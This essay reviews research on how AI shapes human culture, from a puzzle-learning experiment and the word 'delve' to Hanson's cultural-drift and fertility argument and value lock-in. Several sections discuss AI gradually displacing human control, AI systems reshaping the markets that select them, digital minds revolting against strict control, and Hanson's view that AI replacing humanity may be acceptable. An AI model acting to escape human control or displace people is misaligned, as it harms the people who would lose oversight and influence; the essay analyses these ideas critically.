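In 2023 Brinkmann and colleagues described how machines might affect cultural variation, transmission and selection. The game of Go has the longest record of machines adding variation. Professional players' decisions, as rated by a superhuman program, hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Players copied AlphaGo, but they also began to make moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier human players. Something similar may now be starting in mathematics, where Thomas Bloom has reworked one of GPT-6 Astra's proofs.

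Chatbots transmit culture when they pass on what they have learned from human writing. Because they rephrase it, they also pass on habits of their own, including words they use especially often, which podcasters have since picked up.

Peer review is a form of selection, because reviewers help decide which findings enter the scientific literature. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-written reviews are already changing the criteria that all papers must meet, including papers whose authors never used AI.

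People also select among machines. They rate chatbots' answers, and developers train the next version to give more of the answers people liked. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this could favour stories that are easy to believe over ones that are true. Because people and machines influence each other, it is hard to say how much of any cultural change began with a machine. Researchers have found two ways around this problem. They can build a tiny culture in a laboratory, or they can follow a habit so typical of one chatbot that they can recognise it in people.

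### A strategy people rarely find

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study in which 1,155 people recruited online solved puzzles for points. Each puzzle was a network of 12 places connected by 30 links, and a player made ten moves through it. Following a link could add points, subtract points or leave the score unchanged. Players could see only the links leading out of the place they had reached.

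Most people took whichever link paid best at the time. At best, this short-sighted strategy earned 200 points ten times, or 2,000 in all. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 and earn up to

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

The exact maximum varied between puzzles. Nobody played the same puzzle twice, so players had to learn the idea behind the strategy rather than just memorise a route.

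The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. Half the groups were entirely human. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the game by trial and error. A machine trained on 1,000 puzzles in about five minutes, while a person got through six in the same time. Even the machines settled on the short-sighted strategy before they found the better one.

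From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same puzzles on their own. Finally they solved four new puzzles, which the next generation could learn from.

In the human-only groups, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed groups, at least one person in the second generation learned it from the machines, and nine of the 15 groups still had it in the last generation. In each generation after the machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of people in the mixed groups described the strategy of accepting losses in their own words, so at least these players had understood it.

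However, the machines' influence may have been fading. People in mixed groups scored about 405 points more than those in human-only groups just after the machines left, and about 229 points more three generations later. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true gap may not have shrunk. The researchers also counted a group as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, even if most of the others had never learned it.

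If the number of groups with the strategy falls from 15 to nine over three handovers, the strategy survives each handover about 84 per cent of the time. At that rate, fewer than two of the nine would still have it after ten more generations. This may be too pessimistic, because groups in which only one or two people had learned the strategy were probably the first to lose it, and the researchers expect larger populations to keep such discoveries better than groups of eight.

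### Why the discovery survived

The researchers think a machine's discovery will last in human culture only if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works. They had trouble designing a game that met all three conditions. In pilot tests, people discovered the simpler strategies without help and could not learn those that required long, exact sequences of moves. Because the final game was designed to meet these conditions, it is good evidence that people can keep a machine's discovery, but not that they will do so often.

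People also need to copy the right player. In the experiment, 86.7 per cent of learners chose the highest-scoring player, who in the second generation was usually a machine. An earlier version of the research, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), simulated learners choosing at random and found that the lasting benefit from the machines disappeared.

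An older experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, had a weaker result. An algorithm improved people's performance, but the improvement did not last. People also seemed to copy the algorithm less often than they copied humans who had done about equally well. The newer experiment may have avoided this reluctance by hiding which players were machines.

A discovery can be useful without entering human culture in this sense. For example, scientists use AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but it has not yet given them a new intuition about proteins that they could teach to students.

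The game leaves out most of what makes real cultures slow to change. The players all wanted points and could see immediately who had the most, but a community has no such score for raising children or choosing friends. No player's livelihood or reputation depended on the old strategy, and part of each player's bonus depended on how well their learners did. The typical participant finished in under 14 minutes.

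Real AI systems also remain available. People in the game could no longer consult the machines after the first generation, so they had to remember the strategy or lose it. Someone who can ask a chatbot every day has less reason to learn what it can tell them.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the word in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, the latest version of which covers episodes up to April 2026. They chose speech because a writer may paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, whereas someone talking freely has to come up with the word. After removing scripted shows, they had 824,634 episodes, or about 737,000 hours of conversation.

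The table compares how often people said "delve" with an estimate of how often they would have said it without ChatGPT. The estimate combines the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT did not particularly favour, and whose use had followed the same trend as "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
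| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all topics | +9% | −35% |

The early rise is clearest for science and technology, where it was plausibly between 22 and 63 per cent. It was weak in the sample of all topics, and use of the word fell by 7 per cent in sports podcasts.

After ChatGPT's release, 28 of the 36 words it favoured most became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the evidence was strong for only 13. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common than expected. Words that ChatGPT avoided did not become rarer.

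Use of "delve" later fell, starting at about the time newspapers and social media began treating the word as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Yakura and colleagues suspect that people avoided the word so as not to sound like a chatbot. Whatever the cause, the word spread from chatbots to people and then declined within about three years, which is very fast for cultural evolution. Its decline also shows that people do not simply adopt whatever words a chatbot uses.

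The podcasts can't show whether speakers got the word from a chatbot or from other people. In a separate experiment, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

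The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. The effect is about as large as the one people have on each other in conversation. But the experiment tested people only once, a few minutes later, and "mug" and "cup" are easy to swap because the choice has no consequences.

### More alike

A loss of variety would matter more than a few borrowed words. A collective brain depends on people thinking differently from one another, and a chatbot could make their work more similar even as it improves each person's work. If 100 writers ask the same model for a plot, each may get a better one than they would have thought of, but many of the plots may be nearly the same.

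*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction, summarises several experiments in which using a language model made people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a language model to generate ideas felt more productive, but their ideas converged. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. A much larger analysis of 880,000 texts, by Sourati and colleagues, found that AI made the writing simpler and more uniform but left its core content the same.

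Science may be losing variety too. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations of those who didn't, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. Some of the individual advantage may be because productive scientists adopt AI sooner. We would expect the narrowing if AI helps most on questions that already have plenty of data, because each scientist would then have a good reason to work on those questions.

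*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined a subtler kind of variety, the traces that people's first language leaves when they write in a second. These traces are weaker in research abstracts written since language models became common than in earlier ones. When the researchers had one model rewrite all the abstracts, the traces faded by more than they had between the two periods. They call this an upper bound on AI's effect, because many scientists don't use AI to write and others use it only for some passages. A scientist whom reviewers have marked down for imperfect English may welcome weaker traces.

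Changes in opinion are harder to trace than changes in vocabulary. "Delve" worked as a marker because one company's model dominated the market for about 18 months and used the word far more than people did. An opinion about immigration or marriage has many possible sources, and the same chatbot may express it differently to different users. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues cite research in which language models changed people's beliefs in conspiracy theories, which are notoriously hard to shift. That research shows what models can do when used to argue for a conclusion, but not that ordinary requests for recipes or help with email gradually change what people believe. The evidence on vocabulary can't settle this either, because changing an opinion may mean disagreeing with friends in a way that adopting a new word does not.

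### A culture that doesn't need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger danger, in which people lose control of their own civilisation without any sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent, so the economy depends on people being able to work and having money to spend.

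If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would no longer depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push them to replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result, because those that refused would lose to those that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens.

They expect the same in culture as machines take over more artistic work and even companionship. Human cultures have sometimes been terrible for the people in them, and ideologies have led to genocide. But so far every culture has needed living people to carry it on, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies which fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. A method of preparing manioc that leaves too much cyanide in the food harms the people who would teach it to their children, so it is less likely to be passed on. If machines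 made most stories and songs and also chose which ones reached people, harmful ones could keep spreading as long as they held attention or made money.

The problems could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits on shaping public opinion and policy, and so become even richer. Public opinion would then be a poor defence against the economic change.

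*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the cultural part of the argument. People notice when they lose a job or a vote, but culture shapes what they want. If AI gradually changed their preferences, they would feel that they had changed their own minds and would see nothing to resist, so elections and boycotts would offer little protection.

This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a lack of complaints would fit both a serious loss and no loss. The claim that people cannot recognise such a change also seems too strong, since many people noticed "delve" and made fun of it. But a new word is easier to spot than a new preference, and hardly anyone in the picture-guessing experiment noticed even the words.

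### Replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, by examining the mechanisms they depend on. It describes one scenario in which AI systems come to run society without people ever challenging them. That is a large assumption, because people have often resisted new technology and would have years to resist AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance might fail because each institution people might use to resist would be under the same pressure, but they have not shown that this pressure would be stronger than the resistance.

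Audiences may also continue to prefer human work. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people still run for pleasure even though cars are faster, and that a sympathetic message may mean less to someone who learns that a machine wrote it. This preference would keep humans producing some culture, but it would protect human influence less if most people had lost the income from their jobs and could no longer pay for human work.

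Thomas Eisenmann, one of the Max Planck experiment's lead authors, is more hopeful. He says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that people can gain new skills from machines' discoveries if they can understand them. That is true of the puzzle, but the players had to do the work themselves, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which nobody needs people to do such work.

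*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AI. During that first stage, people would still make many of the choices, though AI assistants might influence those choices.

So far the evidence supports one part of the argument, that machines have become a source of human culture. It doesn't show that people have stopped selecting what survives. People seem to have turned against "delve" quickly, and OpenAI's newer models use it less. The more serious steps in the argument depend on AI replacing most human labour, and a change in vocabulary is almost no evidence of whether that will happen.

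### What should people do differently?

A real loss of variety would justify substantial action, though the changes in wording alone would not. Developers usually judge a model by the quality of each answer, so they can't tell whether a million users are getting the same good idea. They could give a model the same request thousands of times and measure how much the answers differ. Scientific journals that allow AI reviewers could avoid using one model for every paper, and teachers could ask students to write down their own ideas before they consult a chatbot. These measures are easy enough to be worth trying before anyone knows exactly how large the effect is.

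The Max Planck results also give AI companies and research funders a reason to pay for explanations of AI discoveries, including explanations of proofs that mathematicians can't yet follow.

It would also make sense to record how people speak and what they believe before AI influences them further. Yakura and colleagues could measure ChatGPT's effect only because they had podcasts from the years before its release. Developers would benefit from such records too, because the new human language they train on is no longer fully independent of AI.

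People can make these decisions without accepting the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Someone who does accept it would also try to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, government and culture, as Kulveit and colleagues propose. The evidence on chatbots is too recent to show much about slow changes in values, such as the cultural drift that worries Hanson.

### Is this just another medium?

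Researchers could have produced most of this evidence without any theory of cultural evolution. Economists developed the method used to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, and psychologists have long known that people adopt the words of those they talk to. Farrell and colleagues compare language models with print and markets, which suggests that the history of earlier media could also be a good guide.

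Brinkmann and colleagues note that media researchers once blamed algorithms for trapping people in "filter bubbles", where they see only what they already agree with, but later gave more weight to users' own choices. Claims about chatbots could need the same correction.

Evolutionary theory is more useful for studying what lasts. A typical study of media effects compares people who saw something with people who didn't. The Max Planck researchers asked whether a strategy would survive after its source had gone and its first learners had been replaced, and they varied how hard the strategy was to discover and learn. Chatbots also differ from television because developers train new models on what people write, including what people have picked up from older models. Guilbeault and colleagues expect this loop to make culture harder to predict, because the models that researchers use to measure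 a culture are also changing it.

It is still unclear whether the theory predicts anything that simpler methods would miss. Han and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-term change as an open question. Vocabulary would be a good test case. Researchers could take the words a new model uses unusually often and predict which will still be common in five years, based on how useful, noticeable and easy to replace each one is. If those predictions were no better than ones based only on how often people had encountered each word, ordinary research on media effects would be enough.

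## Will advanced AI arrive before slow changes in human values matter?

The word "delve" spread from chatbots to people and went out of favour within about three years, but ideas about when to marry, how many children to have or whom to admire usually take generations to change. Robin Hanson thinks these slower changes will eventually end the modern period of rapid innovation. The obvious reply is that AI will have transformed the world long before then, so people making decisions about AI today don't need to know whether he is right.

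### Hanson's argument

Hanson calls the problem "cultural drift", by which he means any change that selection fails to keep in check, not just change by pure chance. He accepts that cultural evolution made humans powerful, but argues in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* that it works only with enough variety, enough selection, and a world that doesn't change too fast.

By his account, all of this was in place a few centuries ago. Most of the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures faced frequent wars, famines and epidemics. The economy took about a thousand years to double, so a norm that suited one generation probably suited the next. These cultures then merged into a hundred or so national cultures, and those into a few world cultures, which are so rich, healthy and peaceful that they almost never die. The world economy now doubles every 20 years.

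Technology avoids the problem because people can test it on a small scale. Hanson's example in *i fear maladaptive culture* is fishing, where anyone can see who catches the most fish for the least effort and copy them. It is much harder to tell which of a successful neighbour's habits produced a good life, so people copy most of them. A single family also can't easily try a different marriage norm, because others punish those who deviate. Testing such a norm requires societies with different norms to compete, and some of them to fail.

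This would matter less if norms didn't change, because those that survived centuries of selection might still work. But Hanson says modern societies treat activists who change moral norms as heroes, whether or not the new norms help a society last. He also doubts that people change their norms for good reasons, because he thinks culture came before reasoning and people still make the choices that are hardest to judge by copying others.

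His main evidence is falling fertility. In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* he points out that healthy species don't decline in times of peace and plenty. He says world births peaked in 2016 and expects the population to start falling in about 30 years. According to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population steady.

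Hanson says two insular religious groups, the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), double in number every 20 years. He thinks such groups are on course to replace the dominant culture, much as Christians took over the Roman Empire. Even at that rate, the Amish, who number about 400,000, would need nearly 290 years to match today's world population.

### Half a century of progress

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is left. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy grows steadily until around when the population peaks, then shrinks as fast as the population. The shrinking economy would produce a finite total, however long it lasted, so the remaining innovation would also be finite.

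Suppose that the economy doubles every *D* years while it grows and halves every *H* years once it shrinks. In suitable units, a growing economy produces *D*(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in *T* years, while a shrinking economy that starts at the same size produces *H* over the whole of the future. Setting the two equal gives

*T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years. If the population halves every 60 years, *T* is about 43. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace.

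| Children per woman | Time for the population to halve | Innovation left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |

The last row is slightly too generous. With replacement at 2.1 and 30-year generations, 1.68 children per woman would halve the population in about 93 years, which leaves 85 years' worth of innovation. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson estimates "a bit over a half century". The date of the peak matters just as much. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed Hanson, cites United Nations projections that the population will peak around 2080. A peak that late would add about 25 years to every row.

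According to the essay, the link between population and innovation is the weakest part of the argument, and two founders of the study of cultural evolution agree. Robert Boyd says that science and engineering now have their own institutions and depend much less on population size than innovation in a village did. He would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but ten billion seems plenty to him. Peter Richerson adds that formal education exposes each person to far more technical knowledge than they would otherwise pick up. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. But Charles Jones, the economist whose models Hanson cites, says that his own results "are not a forecast".

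The collective brain account partly supports Hanson, since a smaller population should make fewer discoveries if nothing else changes. But other changes could offset this for a long time. A world with fewer people could still have more researchers if many more of them went to good schools. Hanson's figures are best read as what would happen if societies found no way to get more innovation out of each person.

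### Is it drift, and is it bad?

A norm is "adaptive", in Hanson's sense, if the people who hold it survive and multiply. An adaptive norm can still be cruel. For example, caring only about one's own group might help that group grow. A reader of Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had stopped changing in 1500, and few people would say yes.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* develops this objection. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection between cultures is working as it should. The losses Hanson fears, such as less innovation and less tolerance, are bad only by the standards of the culture that would disappear. Hanson replied that people value things about their culture, and so have a reason to want it to survive. He also thinks that the fall of a worldwide culture would be very destructive. This is a reasonable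 answer, but it makes his argument a warning to people who like modern culture and doesn't show that the recent changes in norms were for the worse.

Selection between cultures may also never have been as strong as Hanson supposes. A reader of *i fear maladaptive culture* makes this point and wonders whether the ancient Babylonians should have been equally worried. If most old norms spread because people copied their neighbours or obeyed a conqueror, then peasant societies were not eliminating bad norms very effectively, and modern societies have lost less of this selection than Hanson thinks.

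The same reader argues that fertility is an odd choice of evidence because it fell mainly for economic reasons. Women can earn more, fewer children die, and parents no longer need their children's labour. Japan did not have fewer babies to copy the West. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) similarly attributes the decline to modernity, which has made it easy to have no children and more expensive to have a third. He reports that the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries.

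Hanson can accept much of this. His own list of possible causes includes contraception, pensions and long years of education. He thinks that old habits, such as seeking status, now lead people to have fewer children, and that weak selection makes such mistakes slow to correct. To estimate how slow, he asked five language models how much faster healthy cultural evolution would correct them. Their median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275.

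That figure deserves very little weight. The models had no data on how long past societies took to correct such norms, and Hanson's question assumed that cultural evolution had become less healthy. When a reader told a model that culture now evolves much faster than it used to, it answered that modern societies could probably correct their fertility somewhat faster than past ones. Better models of the cultural evolution of fertility would help, but *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) found that researchers had published only a modest number.

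Societies can also correct themselves on purpose, without waiting for the less successful ones to die out. *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy* (Halberstadt 2026) proposes that the government sell a share of each newborn's future taxes to the highest bidder and give the money to the parents. This may not work, but it shows that people have noticed the problem and are looking for a remedy. Hanson has suggested others, such as letting capitalism run more areas of life, or letting small groups follow market estimates of what would help them last. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* is pessimistic about most such ideas because they conflict with the values that have drifted.

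### What if AI comes first?

Even if Hanson is right about all of this, it may have no bearing on AI. A child born in 2027 won't start work until the 2040s, so today's birth rates can hardly change the size of the workforce before then. A population that halves every 60 years shrinks by only about 1 per cent a year. Hanson thinks that an economy of digital minds might double every few months. Even an economy that doubled once a year would make up for a century of population decline in less than two years. If such an economy is coming soon, a forecast of how fewer births will affect innovation in 2090 won't apply.

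*Considerations on Cultural Drift* takes roughly this view. Its author expects the next 50 years to transform human nature and society, and thinks that growth in computing could more than compensate for a shrinking population. In *The Fertility Crash Will Make the World a Small Town*, Cowen (2026) imagines countries with shrinking populations sharing the world with billions of AI agents. He expects the financial rewards of being human to rise, because many jobs will still need people to do complicated physical work or persuade others.

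Hanson agrees that human-level AI would solve the population problem, provided digital minds could fully replace human ones, but he doesn't expect it soon. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put it at least a century away. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* he says it will be "quite a challenge" to get there before innovation stops. So his fear of drift depends heavily on his forecast for AI.

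Most recent forecasts are much earlier than his. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

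The condition is easy to overlook. Someone who gave the experts' median answer to both questions would put the chance of such AI by 2050 at only 40 per cent. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and AI could transform the economy before it met such a demanding definition.

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to advance much faster, tracks METR's time horizon for AI tasks. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that it doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 2,000 hours, a full working year, in the second half of 2028. But a model that succeeds at half of a set of well-defined tasks can't necessarily replace the people who do them. In July 2026, the public forecast on Metaculus was that the first general AI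 system would arrive in October 2032.

Hanson's formula shows how much the date matters. Suppose human-level AI needs a fixed amount of further innovation, and the economy peaks in 2054 and then halves every 60 years.

| Arrival of AI if the economy kept growing | Arrival on Hanson's assumptions |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2050 |
| 2080 | About 2105 |
| 2100 | Never, unless growth resumes |

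If AI arrives in 2030, falling fertility will have had no noticeable effect on it, so the argument from timing is right about population and innovation. In this simple model, the same is true if AI arrives in 2050, but norms will have had much more time to change by then. A child born in 2026 will be 24 and will have grown up with chatbots. That generation's ideas about what to leave to a machine could affect how governments and companies use AI, even if they don't affect when it arrives.

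In the model, if AI would have taken until 2080 at the old pace, population decline delays it by a quarter of a century, so anyone who wants AI sooner has a reason to care about birth rates. A slightly harder problem might remain unsolved for centuries. The model probably exaggerates the delay, because AI research has grown far faster than the economy and its share could keep growing. Still, the argument from timing depends on the forecast, and the experts' answers imply a substantial chance that AI will arrive late.

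### Would digital minds drift too?

Even if advanced AI arrived early, it would solve only the population problem. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether it would also solve the problem of drifting norms. Digital minds modeled on humans would get their values from human culture, and those values could keep changing with too little selection. Because digital minds would speed up all change, he compares selection and drift with their overall pace of change.

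He expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger. If the law allowed people to make them freely, there would soon be so many that their wages fell to the cost of running them, and those with unhelpful norms could fail, as poor societies did a few centuries ago. He is less sure how much their cultures would vary, because easy communication would push them towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the change from humans to machines in different ways. He sees no reason why their norms would naturally drift much faster or slower than ours.

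If people controlled AI so strictly that digital minds had to follow human norms and could not form their own cultures, those minds would inherit whatever is wrong with ours, and Hanson thinks all of civilisation would keep drifting until they revolted. He considers this a neglected downside of work on AI safety. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he is a little more hopeful, because people who don't want capitalism to run more of their own lives may still let it run much of the world of AI. Competition for profit could then select among AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. He thinks people could prevent this by loving AI too much and protecting it from the market, or by fearing it and tying it to human culture by law.

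A reader of that post asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Another points out that "adaptive" means something different for AI. A human culture is adaptive if its people survive and have children, while an AI in a market is adaptive if it makes enough profit for its owner to run more copies of it. A company that stopped employing people, or even stopped selling to them, might do very well by that standard. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, warns of this kind of competition. Successful AI systems could also change the laws and markets that select among them, so profit might not continue to depend on pleasing human customers.

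This objection troubles Hanson less than it would most people, because he thinks of AI as humanity's descendants. Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* summarises an interview in which he argues that AI replacing humans may be a natural part of civilisation's evolution. People who share that view would consider a thriving AI culture a success even if few humans were left, but others probably wouldn't see it as a solution to falling birth rates.

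Hanson's worry about strict control is more persuasive, but it applies only to some kinds of control. An AI that enforced the norms of 2030 forever would preserve their mistakes, but one that did what living people asked would leave them free to change their minds, and might help them test different ways of living. The second kind of AI wouldn't fix cultural drift, but it wouldn't stop people from trying to fix it.

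### Technology and the survival of values

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, doubts that changes in values have been the main cause of long-run social change. He thinks the technology and economy of farming led people, to a significant degree, to become less egalitarian and more willing to keep slaves. Those changes in values weren't why people took up farming. He guesses that without such technological and economic change, the average society of AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did.

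Garfinkel accepts that chance differences between cultures can be important and long-lasting. Someone replying to him gave the example of vegetarianism, which has been far more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have similar climates and crops. Such differences matter a great deal to the animals. But over long enough periods, Garfinkel expects the available technology to favour some kinds of society over others. He adds that random drift might become more important if selection became much weaker, so his view does not entirely rule out Hanson's.

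If Garfinkel is right, AI will arrive before the slow changes in values are complete and will also alter which norms people can sustain. Respect for hard work, for example, may be difficult to maintain in a society where machines do most of the work, whatever people thought about it beforehand. It is therefore risky to assume that any of today's trends in values will continue after advanced AI arrives. People who care about a particular value also have reason to ask what kind of economy would support it, as well as how to persuade others to hold it.

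AI also might not preserve the limits that biology puts on human values. In nearly every human society, many adults have loved their children, and a culture that completely suppressed that love would not last long. Digital minds don't need such attachment to multiply. If they came to make most decisions, values could change faster and further than they did after the invention of farming.

### Fixing the values of the moment

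William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could fix in place whatever values are dominant when it arrives. An early arrival would then make present values more important. He compares a society to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only while it is hot. An AI could preserve values because it doesn't age and a perfect copy of it has the same goals as the original, whereas human rulers die and their successors want different things.

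*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, published by Forethought) describes how an institution could use AI to keep its aims unchanged for a very long time. It could store many copies of a digital mind that understood those aims, compare the copies to detect errors or tampering, and consult them whenever it was unclear what the aims required. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, the institution would no longer have to worry about its soldiers changing their minds.

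On this view, slow changes in values can still matter. Attitudes to slavery took centuries to change. If someone had frozen the world's values in 1700, slavery might still be legal everywhere. People in 2030 may have moral blind spots that later generations would correct, and AI could prevent them from doing so.

But under this argument, the current speed of norm drift matters little, because another four years of drift would hardly alter the values that AI fixed in 2030. The values built up over centuries would matter more, and who gets to choose from them would matter most. If a few people controlled the first very powerful AI, their opinions would count for far more than the average opinion of humanity. Over four years, it is easier to influence who controls AI, and whether anyone can later overrule it, than to change what billions of people value. If AI arrives in 2050 or 2080, gradual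 changes in public values are more likely to affect the outcome.

Values might still change after advanced AI arrives. A single world power might be able to keep them fixed, but several competing powers would each be under pressure to adopt whatever helped them win. Garfinkel's point suggests that new technology could also make old values harder to keep. Nobody has tested whether an AI's goals would survive centuries of repairs, upgrades and unfamiliar situations. The possibility of permanently fixed values is serious because they would be so hard to reverse, but the technical means to preserve a set of values would not ensure that anyone could agree on one and enforce it.

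Hanson and MacAskill disagree about what should happen to values after advanced AI arrives. Hanson wants competition to select among AI cultures, even if the winners care about different things from us. MacAskill wants societies to keep their options open long enough to work out which values are worth keeping. Yet Hanson has reason to oppose an AI that permanently enforces its makers' norms, because those norms may not last, and MacAskill has reason to oppose it too, because they may be wrong.
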